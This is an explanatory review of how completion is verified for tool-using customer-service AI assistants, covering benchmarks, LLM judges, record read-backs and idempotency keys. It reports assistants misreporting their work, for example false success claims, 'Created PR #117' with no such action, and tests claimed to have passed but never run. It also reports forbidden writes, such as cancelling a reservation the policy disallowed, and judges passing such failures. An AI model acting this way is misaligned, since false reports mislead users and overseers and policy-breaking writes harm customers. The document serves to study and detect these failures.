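Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a remedy. It covers 16 domains, including banking, travel and calendars. After each turn, a program tests state conditions, such as whether a calendar event exists, and the attempt can't pass if a required condition fails. Irrelevant fields therefore shouldn't affect the result, but an unwanted change is caught only if a condition tests for it.

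If a function call fails, the assistant has a limited chance to read the error and try again before the turn ends. In the lamp shop, an assistant that got the order number wrong could correct it and still pass, but the log would show the correction.

A language model judges only what is hard to express as state conditions, such as whether the assistant explained the result clearly or followed the policy. It can fail an attempt that meets all the conditions, but it can't override a failed condition. If the records contain no return for the lamp, the attempt fails even if the assistant's message is convincing.

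The researchers tested the automatic check with six models on 70 tasks each. Experts agreed with its verdict in 401 of 420 attempts (95.5%). The other 19 were successes that the check had marked as failures.

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas (of 70) | Passed by experts (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
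| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

Even this small number of errors affects comparisons between models. The experts passed GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini equally often, but GPT-4o-mini scored four tasks below GLM-5 on Tool-Veritas. The experts also passed Sonnet-4.6 and MiniMax-M3 equally often, but Sonnet-4.6 led by four tasks on the benchmark.

The absence of false passes is encouraging, but it is based on few failures. The experts judged only 55 of the 420 attempts to be failures, and 29 of those came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model. With no false passes among 55 failures, the true rate could still be around 5%. A stronger model's failures might also be harder to detect, since its records may be almost right.

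The results provide even less evidence about the restricted judge, which changed the outcome only twice. The state conditions accepted 348 attempts and the final verdict accepted 346. At least 17 of the 19 false fails must therefore come from the state conditions, so some of these conditions were still too strict.

Tool-Veritas's 95.5% agreement is higher than the roughly 90% that the audit found for τ²-bench, but the comparison isn't fair. The same researchers audited τ²-bench and designed Tool-Veritas, and the tasks and most of the models were different. Easy tasks with clear results would produce high agreement under almost any check. Vaghasiya and colleagues present the numbers as support for the design, not as a controlled ranking. A better test would be to write Tool-Veritas conditions for existing τ²-bench tasks, apply both checks to the same attempts, and have experts who worked on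 neither benchmark judge the attempts without seeing either verdict.

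## Can a language model judge completion from the transcript?

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the transcript of a conversation and decides whether the assistant completed the task. Unlike the earlier checks, it doesn't require anyone to write down the right outcome in advance, so a company can run it on any conversation, including those with real customers. But in most studies so far, judges mark a large share of failed attempts as completed.

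### How an LLM judge works

The developer first chooses the judge's input, which includes at least the customer's request and the assistant's final reply. For most judges, it also includes the other messages and the function calls with their results. For some, it includes the policy or the reference calls too.

The developer then chooses the question. It can be as broad as "Did the assistant complete the task?" or as narrow as "Did the customer agree before the assistant registered the return?" Some developers prompt the judge for a verdict on every step. The judge usually writes its reasoning before its verdict and may add a confidence score.

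A judge's verdict can vary, so developers often ask for more than one. They may take the majority of three or five verdicts, or combine verdicts from different models.

Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is typical. It reads the customer's reason for contact and then the conversation, with up to 600 characters of each function result. If the whole text exceeds 12,000 characters, a program cuts out the middle. The judge gives two verdicts, and if they disagree, the result counts as a pass. They disagreed only about 2% of the time, so this rule made little difference. The judge also sees the simulated customer's instructions, which a live service wouldn't have.

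### The case for a judge

A judge needs no reference answer and can accept any valid outcome, such as a refund to G4 when the lamp customer has said either gift card is fine. It can also assess what the assistant said, so it could catch the false sentence about the credit card.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) shows that strict rules can reject many successful attempts. Experts labeled 1,302 attempts by assistants that operate web browsers. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The assistant correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the benchmark's rule fails it because the answer must contain only the park's name. Across the benchmarks, the official rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, while a GPT-4o judge passed 83.1%.

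The judge was also more lenient than the rules. About 30% of the attempts it passed had failed, compared with 16% of those the rules passed. The share was at least 30% for each of the other 11 judges. The table shows the resulting success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Assistant | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
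| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's scores were too high for every assistant, and the rule-based scores were too low. Both methods also scored Qwen2.5-VL slightly higher than GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher.

### Four evaluators, one set of conversations

Im compared evaluators on tasks with function calls and a written policy. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, made 2,160 attempts at 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. In three quarters of the attempts, the assistant also had extra checks before changing records, as part of a separate experiment. Four evaluators scored every attempt: τ²-bench's own state-based scoring, the judge, the same judge with the policy, and a simple check of two facts.

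The judge's two verdicts on the same conversation agreed 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with state-based scoring only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that state-based scoring failed, and failed only 17 that state-based scoring passed.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 attempts without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the reference answers. They decided whether the assistant had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the records or leave them alone. They settled their disagreements in a meeting. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 attempts. Im also calculated how well a rule that passes every attempt would do.

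| Evaluator | Agreement on task | Agreement on policy | Agreement on changing records | Wrongly passed (task) | Wrongly failed (task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Two-fact check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

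The last two columns are shares of all attempts. About 43% of attempts failed, so a wrong-pass share of 39.9% means the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures, while state-based scoring passed about 16%. A company that relied on this judge would have measured a success rate of about 95% when the true rate was about 57%.

The judge was barely more accurate than a program that passes every attempt. Its 98.2% agreement with itself doesn't show that it is accurate, because that program would agree with itself 100% of the time. On policy compliance, none of the four evaluators did better than a rule that labels every attempt compliant.

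### The two-fact check

The fourth evaluator checks whether the task required a change to the records and whether the assistant made one, which gives four possible outcomes. It determines the first from the benchmark's reference calls and the second from the log of function calls, ignoring writes that returned an error.

| | The assistant registers a return | The assistant changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
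| The lamp has arrived, so the task calls for a return | Correct action | Missed action |
| The lamp hasn't arrived, so the policy forbids a return | Forbidden write | Correct refusal |

The two-fact check needs no language model, but it doesn't cover what the write contains, so returning the rug instead of the lamp would count as a correct action. It caught 24 of the 53 labeled attempts with a wrong decision about changing the records. Of the 29 it missed, 25 involved an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

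The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes. In a typical attempt Im describes, an airline customer asks for a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The assistant cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the attempt. The two-fact check caught all 11 writes, but the judge passed them all, whether or not it had the policy. When it read complete transcripts instead of shortened ones, it still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

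The 11 attempts are better evidence of the judges' weakness than of the two-fact check's strength, despite the check's perfect result. An attempt was included in this group only if it contained an unexpected write, which is exactly what the check looks for. The check also had part of the answer key, which the judges didn't.

### What a stronger judge changes

Im also gave the 120 complete transcripts to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model. The annotators judged that the assistant had done everything right in 55 of these attempts.

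| Judge | Agreement on task | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct attempts failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 13.1% of attempts and wrongly failed 13.2%. These errors nearly cancel, so it would report close to the right success rate even though about one in four of its verdicts was wrong. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but marked most of the correct attempts as failures.

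Some of those 40 failures may be defensible. The annotators judged policy compliance by the situation at the end of the conversation, so they ignored missteps that the assistant later corrected. A strict judge could fail an attempt for such a misstep, or for the kind of minor procedural slip that *Willful Disobedience* counted.

The study has other limits. The assistants were already old when the study was published, and all the models came from OpenAI. One of the two annotators was the author, and the other worked at the same company. Working separately, they agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time, and 74% after they narrowed the definition. Corrected for chance, the second figure is about 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. There were also only 11 forbidden writes, so passing 6 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

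### Confident closing messages

Advani offers an explanation for the wrong passes, based on 9,876 τ²-bench attempts by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes, in which the assistant claimed in its last message to have completed the action.

Advani tested how well five judges, each with five prompts, could distinguish false successes from real ones. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 without the assistant's last message and 0.58 with it. The full task specification raised its score only to 0.63, so a lack of information can't be the main problem.

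The judges also compared false successes with honest failures, in which the assistant admitted that it couldn't finish. Both groups had failed, but the judges rated the honest failures much more likely to be failures. A developer who chose between assistants on this basis could pick the one that misreports more often. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found similarly weak results with a single prompt on other data.

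Lù and colleagues saw the same tendency in web tasks. A user asked an assistant to buy cereal, and the assistant only put the box in the cart, but the judge wrote that the assistant had purchased it.

A much simpler program, which uses the frequency of words and word pairs, did better than the judges in Advani's study. It scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best judge found only 13% at the same flag rate.

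But the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test set and nearly half of the judge's. When half of a set is false successes, flagging 10% of the set can catch at most a fifth of them, so the judge's 13% recall was out of a possible 20% or so. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, so the fairer comparison is 0.83 for the program against 0.64 for the judge. The program also needs labeled examples from the same kind of service. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7.

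### What the judge has to check

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much depends on the judge's input and instructions. The test uses a simulated support desk where a script handles every request correctly. A program then inserts one fault into a correct run, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Each faulty run therefore has a clean original, and Mohammadi calculates

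Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 45% of the faults that left the outcome intact, but it also flagged 33% of the clean runs. For these faults, Δ was only about 0.05. When a fault doesn't change the reply, this judge gets the same input for the faulty run and its original, so it can't tell them apart.

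The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. The instructions mattered as well as the visible steps. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on those faults was 0.69 instead of 1.

Even the careful version of the judge often missed false statements in the assistant's reply. In some runs, the program added a false sentence to the reply, such as a claim that the assistant had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four added sentences all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. It checked the steps but seldom compared the reply with them.

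The step-by-step judge was also less successful with natural faults than with inserted ones. When a model handled 60 requests itself, a rule-based check found 13 faulty conversations, and the judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the assistant had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a solution.

A judge's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. A smaller model in Mohammadi's test found 99% of the faults, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 runs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that a judge found a problem in 24 of 29 failed retail conversations (83%), while rules based on error status found one in 31%. Because all 29 conversations had failed, the result doesn't show how often the judge would flag a successful one.

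### References and repeated verdicts

A judge can also work with a reference answer. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score planned function calls for 3,808 tasks, with and without the correct calls for reference. The judges scored the choice of functions, the argument names, the order and how fully the calls covered the request. A program scored the same four points by fixed rules, and the researchers measured how closely the judges' scores matched the program's.

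The match worsened as the requests became vaguer, about 1.5 times as fast without a reference. On the hardest requests without a reference, all six judges averaged between 78% and 80%, so choosing a stronger judge hardly helped. The judges assessed plans rather than conversations, so these percentages don't measure how well judges would detect a false refund claim.

A reference didn't help every judge. It lowered the match by 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro and by 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues attribute these drops to the judges following the reference's order too closely and rejecting other valid orders.

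Asking a judge the same question several times helps only if it makes different mistakes each time. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. Of the 42 false promises that the majority vote missed, the judge had missed 32 all three times. Verma and colleagues combined six judges into a jury, which did no better than its best member. The judges agreed with one another more often without a reference (92.6%) than with one (79.1%), partly because they were prompted to give full marks by default. Agreement among judges can therefore come from a shared bias toward passing.

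### Whether the explanation is right

A judge's reasons can help a developer find a fault even when its overall verdict is unreliable. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had people check 1,131 errors that judges had flagged in customer-service and data-analysis tasks. People fully agreed with 49%. In another 26%, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly, and in 25% it shouldn't have flagged anything. The best judge found the right step about 88% of the time and gave a sound explanation about 65%.

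More reasoning reduced false alarms. With little reasoning, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags were unjustified, compared with 16% when it reasoned at length. Pisupati and colleagues checked only errors that a judge had flagged, so we can't tell from their data how many it missed. In Verma and colleagues' test, turning reasoning on or off changed the match by at most 0.3 points, perhaps because filling in a fixed scoring form takes less thought than finding an unknown mistake.

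### Training a judge

Developers can also train a model specifically for judging. In *Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Tool-Verifier-7B on simulated shop conversations. Positive examples had to match the reference state and satisfy a committee of language models, while negative examples had to fail both tests.

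On 165 conversations that people had checked, the trained model wrongly passed 20 and GPT-4o wrongly passed 38. But the trained model wrongly failed more good conversations, 17 against GPT-4o's 11. In one case, the assistant changed an order without asking the customer to confirm the details. The trained model detected this, while a general model ten times its size passed the conversation because the customer seemed happy.

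However, the training examples, both positive and negative, exclude conversations that look fine to the committee but leave the wrong records. These are the hardest cases for general judges, and the 165 test conversations may also contain few of them. Sun and colleagues' results therefore don't show that training solves the problem of convincing false claims.

### When to use a judge

A judge is a poor way to measure a success rate if it passes most failures. In principle, a company could correct for its errors by rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate, where *a* is the share of successes rejected and *b* the share of failures accepted:

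*p* = (measured rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For Im's main judge, *a* is about 0.03 and *b* about 0.92, so the denominator is only about 0.045. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate would shift the estimate by about 22 points, compared with about two points for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. A correction is therefore practical only if the judge can already distinguish successes from failures fairly well, and if *a* and *b* come from conversations similar to the company's own.

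A judge is more useful for narrow questions that a program can't settle from the records. In the lamp shop, a program can check whether the return exists and where the refund is going. The judge can decide whether the customer agreed beforehand and whether the assistant described the refund correctly. Like Tool-Veritas's judge, it should be able to fail an attempt with correct records but not pass one with wrong records. It also needs the order record in its input. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to look up such evidence in the system the assistant worked on. A judge like this could call `get_order(17)` after the conversation and compare the record with the assistant's last message.

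## What can be checked in a live service that has no reference answer?

The lamp shop has no reference state for a real customer, because nobody has written down in advance how her records should end up. But its policy requires her to confirm the details, so software can save "order 17, lamp, G3" when she says yes and check the assistant's work against it. If the assistant misunderstood her and she said yes without paying attention, every check based on these details will still pass.

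### Refusing to move on

The simplest safeguard is a program that won't continue until a required call has run. In *AgentTask required tool-call enforcement best practice*, a discussion on the forum of the voice assistant platform LiveKit, a developer asks what to do when the model talks to the caller but skips the required function call. The answer points to a demo that asks for permission to record. The model has one function for "yes" and one for "no", and only the code inside those functions can end the task. If the caller agrees and the model replies "Great, thank you" without calling a function, the task stays open.

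In the lamp shop, the code that ends the task would go inside `return_item`, after the line that receives the order system's confirmation. If it came before that line, the return would count as completed even if an outage had stopped it. The assistant also needs a way to end the task without a return, such as a function for "changed her mind", or it would be stuck in a task it can't finish. The pattern guarantees only that the function ran, so a model could still call the "yes" function after a caller says "maybe".

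Software can also enforce rules about what must come before or after a call. *Soteria* (2026) applies rules such as reading a file back after every write. On 43 tasks, an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 tasks without enforcement and in none with it. Enforcement is meant to prevent violations, so this doesn't show that the assistant completed more tasks. Writes also fell from 281 to 62, which could mean fewer careless writes or less work done.

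### Reading the record back

After a write, a program can call `get_order(17)` and compare the result with the confirmed details. It has to check the record's contents as well as its existence. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of assistants that work across several devices, found that assistants often checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned successfully. Others tried to save or send something and declared the task complete without checking the result.

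Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, express this check as a condition that holds only if every expected effect is present. For the lamp it could be

*C* = [the lamp has exactly one active return] × [its refund goes to G3] × [the rug has no return]

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. An employee has to write such a condition for each write tool, but not for each customer, because the program can fill in the order, item and card from the confirmed details.

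Xu and colleagues use the term *agency closure* for the full sequence of carrying out an authorised action, observing the new state, comparing it with the intended one, repairing any mismatch and telling the user the outcome.

### When no answer arrives

Suppose the assistant sends `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)` and the connection times out. The order system may never have received the call, it may have registered the return but the reply was lost, or the call may still be in a queue and go through later. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that a program whose connection breaks partway through an exchange can't tell whether trying again is safe.

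If `return_item` only changed the lamp's status to "returned", repeating the call would do no harm. But if it creates a new return each time, the customer could get two returns and two $40 refunds for one lamp. The table shows how many returns each response would produce, assuming that a lookup always shows the current records.

| What the assistant does | Call never arrived | Return registered, reply lost | Call still in the queue |
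|---|---|---|---|
| Retries at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks up the order, retries if it shows no return | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retries with the original request identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the customer it's done | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two responses leave the same records, but only the last is honest, and it gives someone a reason to check later.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services over 25,930 attempts. When the reply to a call was lost, the six stronger models created duplicates in only 0.5% of attempts, because they usually checked whether the call had gone through before retrying. When the call itself was late, they created duplicates in 56% of attempts, because they checked, found nothing, and sent it again before the first one had gone through.

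Li proves that looking can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a lost call leads the assistant to finish the task within time *T*, which it can do only by sending the call again. Let λ be how long a change takes to show up in a lookup, and δ how late the original call runs. If

δ > *T* + λ

then everything the assistant sees before it retries is the same as if the call had been lost. It therefore retries in both cases, and the late call creates a duplicate.

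Waiting before checking helps if the delay has a known limit. When late calls always ran after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of attempts. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84%, but an attempt took 50 minutes on average, longer than most customers would stay on the line.

### Identifiers that make a retry safe

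The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that marks two requests as the same intended action. For the lamp, it works like this:

1. Before the first call, the shop's software creates a random identifier and stores it with the confirmed details.
2. It sends the identifier along with `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`.
3. If the call times out, the software sends the same call with the same identifier.
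4. The order system checks whether it has already received that identifier. If so, it doesn't register another return.

The payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any repeat, even if that result was an error. In Li's simulated billing service, which follows Stripe's rules, a repeated key with different arguments causes an error. A retry that accidentally switched the refund from G3 to G4 would therefore fail instead of creating a second refund. The protection lasts only as long as the service keeps the key.

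Li then let every write accept a key and tested four models. Duplicates from late calls fell from 61% to 9%, and duplicates from calls that the network delivered twice fell from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 late-call retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from assistants that had sent the first call without a key or had made up a new key for the retry.

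Relying on the model to reuse the right key is therefore risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models both a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt described the invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A shop can avoid the problem if its own software stores and attaches the key.

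### Why "unknown" has to be a possible status

When a system doesn't accept keys or a lookup lags behind the records, the program that checks the records needs a third answer besides "done" and "not done". The verifier from Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues returns true, false or unknown. After an ambiguous error, their software waits and then checks the condition. It reports success if the result is true, repeats the call with the same key if it is false, and waits and checks again if it is unknown.

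When simulated faults were frequent, this lowered the share of attempts with duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in an invoice task. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts. The comparison also favors the new method, because the prompt for the ordinary assistant told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate run, an assistant that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the full method, and produced duplicates in 20% of attempts, compared with 28%. That run is too small to rank the two, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking.

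A service that measures how well its assistant handles timeouts should count unknown outcomes separately. Liu and colleagues point out that a count of duplicates alone favours an assistant that never retries, while a count of correct final states alone rewards a reckless retry that happens to work. In the lamp shop, the assistant could say, "I couldn't confirm the return. Please don't submit it again; we'll email you." A program or an employee would check the order later.

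An unreliable lookup can lead to more duplicates than having no lookup. In Li's test, the stronger models created duplicates in 28% to 31% of attempts when a write without a key could be looked up, but in 13% when it couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the truth, so a real employee might help less. A safety layer can also make a model ask less often. When GPT-6 Sol received a message that the software would verify the records before any retry, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from late calls rose from 50% to 71%.

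### Comparing claims with the log

Li's assistants reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts that left a duplicate. False claims are also common in simpler failures. Advani found them in nearly half of the failed airline and retail attempts in τ²-bench, but in only 3% of the failed telecom attempts. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the phone, which may discourage false claims, though Advani cautions that a single domain can't establish the cause. The rate also varies by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

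A program can look for claims in the assistant's message before sending it, and match each one with the log of executed calls.

| The assistant's claim | Evidence the program should require |
|---|---|
| "I've registered your return." | A successful `return_item` for the lamp, and a lookup that shows the return |
| "Your refund is on its way." | A payment to G3; a registered return isn't enough |
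| "The rug is unaffected." | No active return for the rug |
| "I've emailed you a label." | A successful call that sends email, which this assistant doesn't have |

Claims with no matching action in the log are the easiest to catch. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an assistant that reported "Created PR #117" (a proposed code change), although its log contained only lookups. Other assistants said that tests had passed when they hadn't run any. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes linking every claim to a quoted passage of the log, with the passage's position and a hash, so that a reviewer can find the evidence and confirm that nobody has altered it.

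A claim about a real action is harder to catch when only the details are wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. One assistant passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different branch from the pull request's. A program that only looked for a successful upload would have accepted this claim, so the check also has to compare the claim with the call's arguments.

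The program also has to recognise claims. Advani used text patterns such as "successfully" and "has been" to separate false claims from honest admissions of failure. The results agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 failed attempts, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. In a live service, the program would also have to work out which action a claim refers to, even when the claim doesn't name one, as in "You're all set!"

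### Stating whether a write should happen

The two-fact check in Im's study used a benchmark to determine whether a task called for a change. Im suggests that a live service could specify this for each type of request. In the lamp shop, "Where is my order?" should never lead to a write. "I want to return something" should lead to one if the order has arrived and the customer has confirmed the details, but not otherwise, so the program also has to read the delivery status. If the assistant cancels a return during a conversation about delivery times, the program can send that conversation to an employee.

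This takes much less work than writing a reference state for every customer, but it depends on identifying the request correctly, which gets harder when a customer asks for two things at once. Im recommends storing the traces, recalculating the results for each new version of the software, and having people review only the cases where the result changes.

### Checks before each write

Stopping a bad write is better than finding it afterwards. In a second experiment on the same 2,160 attempts, Im tested whether a language model could stop bad writes. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, reviewed each proposed change before the software executed it. The four setups differed in what happened when the verifier flagged a change.

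| Setup | What happens after an objection |
|---|---|
| No checks | There is no verifier |
| Verification | The software logs the objection and makes the change anyway |
| Verification and correction | The assistant revises its proposal up to twice, and the last version goes ahead |
| Verification, correction and safe termination | If the verifier still objects, the software blocks the change and hands the conversation to a person |

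Without checks, the assistants made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 attempts (11.1%). The rate was 19.3% in the airline tasks and 0.8% in retail, where few tasks call for a refusal. Only the last setup can block a write, and Im compared it with no checks for two models in each domain. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. For GPT-4.1-mini on airline tasks, 11 matched pairs had a forbidden write only without checks, and 4 had one only with checks. For GPT-4.1, there were 9 of each.

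The checks may have made GPT-4.1 worse at deciding whether to change the records in retail tasks. In 17 pairs, it decided correctly only when there were no checks, and in 4 it did so only when there were. Im traced two of the failures to the summary that the verifier received. The summary contained the latest 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, and was reduced to 8 messages if the total exceeded 6,000 characters.

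In one case, the order's status began at character 950 of a function result, so the summary left it out. The verifier rejected a valid change five times because it couldn't confirm the status, and the software ended the conversation. In the other, the customer had proved her identity early, but long function results pushed that exchange out of the summary. The verifier flagged her as unauthenticated, and the assistant eventually gave up. Such cuts were more common in retail, where 59.4% of function results exceeded 800 characters, than in the airline tasks, where 27.5% did.

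Missing evidence explains why the verifier rejected valid changes. It explains less fully why some forbidden writes still got through, since the verifier must have approved them in the last setup. The summary may have left out the facts that made those writes forbidden, or the model may have misjudged facts it had. Im didn't repair the summary and repeat the experiment, so the result shows only that these particular checks failed, and other checks before a write might still work. In the lamp shop, a program could fetch the delivery status and the customer's login status and pass them to the verifier as separate fields, which no length limit would cut.

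### A verifier inside the assistant's loop

A verifier can also review each result after the call and send the assistant back to try again. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes HEART, a system that works this way. One copy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, plans the steps, another fills in the values, a third wraps and calls each tool, and a fourth verifies the result. The verifier applies four criteria, and failing any of them leads to feedback and a new plan.

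| Criterion | Question for the lamp task |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Did the call register a return for the lamp? |
| Argument consistency | Do the order, item and card match the customer's request? |
| Execution validity | Did the function run without an error and return the expected kind of result? |
| Constraint satisfaction | Did the return comply with the shop's rules? |

When Jin and colleagues removed the verifier, the pass rate on ToolBench, a test with thousands of public tools, fell from 75.1% to 47.6%. On NESTFUL, where one call's output becomes the next call's input, the share of fully correct sequences fell from 44% to 15%. Keeping the verifier but allowing no new plans gave the same scores as removing it, so the gain comes from trying again after a failed check. The ToolBench pass rate was 51.4% with one new plan, 65.9% with two and 75.1% with three, and then levelled off.

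These gains may not carry over to a shop. Jin and colleagues didn't test HEART without its verifier on customer-service tasks, where a second attempt can do damage. The verifier receives the result, the planned step and the tool's description, but not the conversation, so it might miss that a refund went to G4 when the customer had asked for G3. It also runs after the call, when the return already exists, so a new plan could register a second one. HEART's instructions call for more retries on financially critical actions than on lookups. Retrying a refund that has timed out is dangerous unless every retry carries the original identifier.
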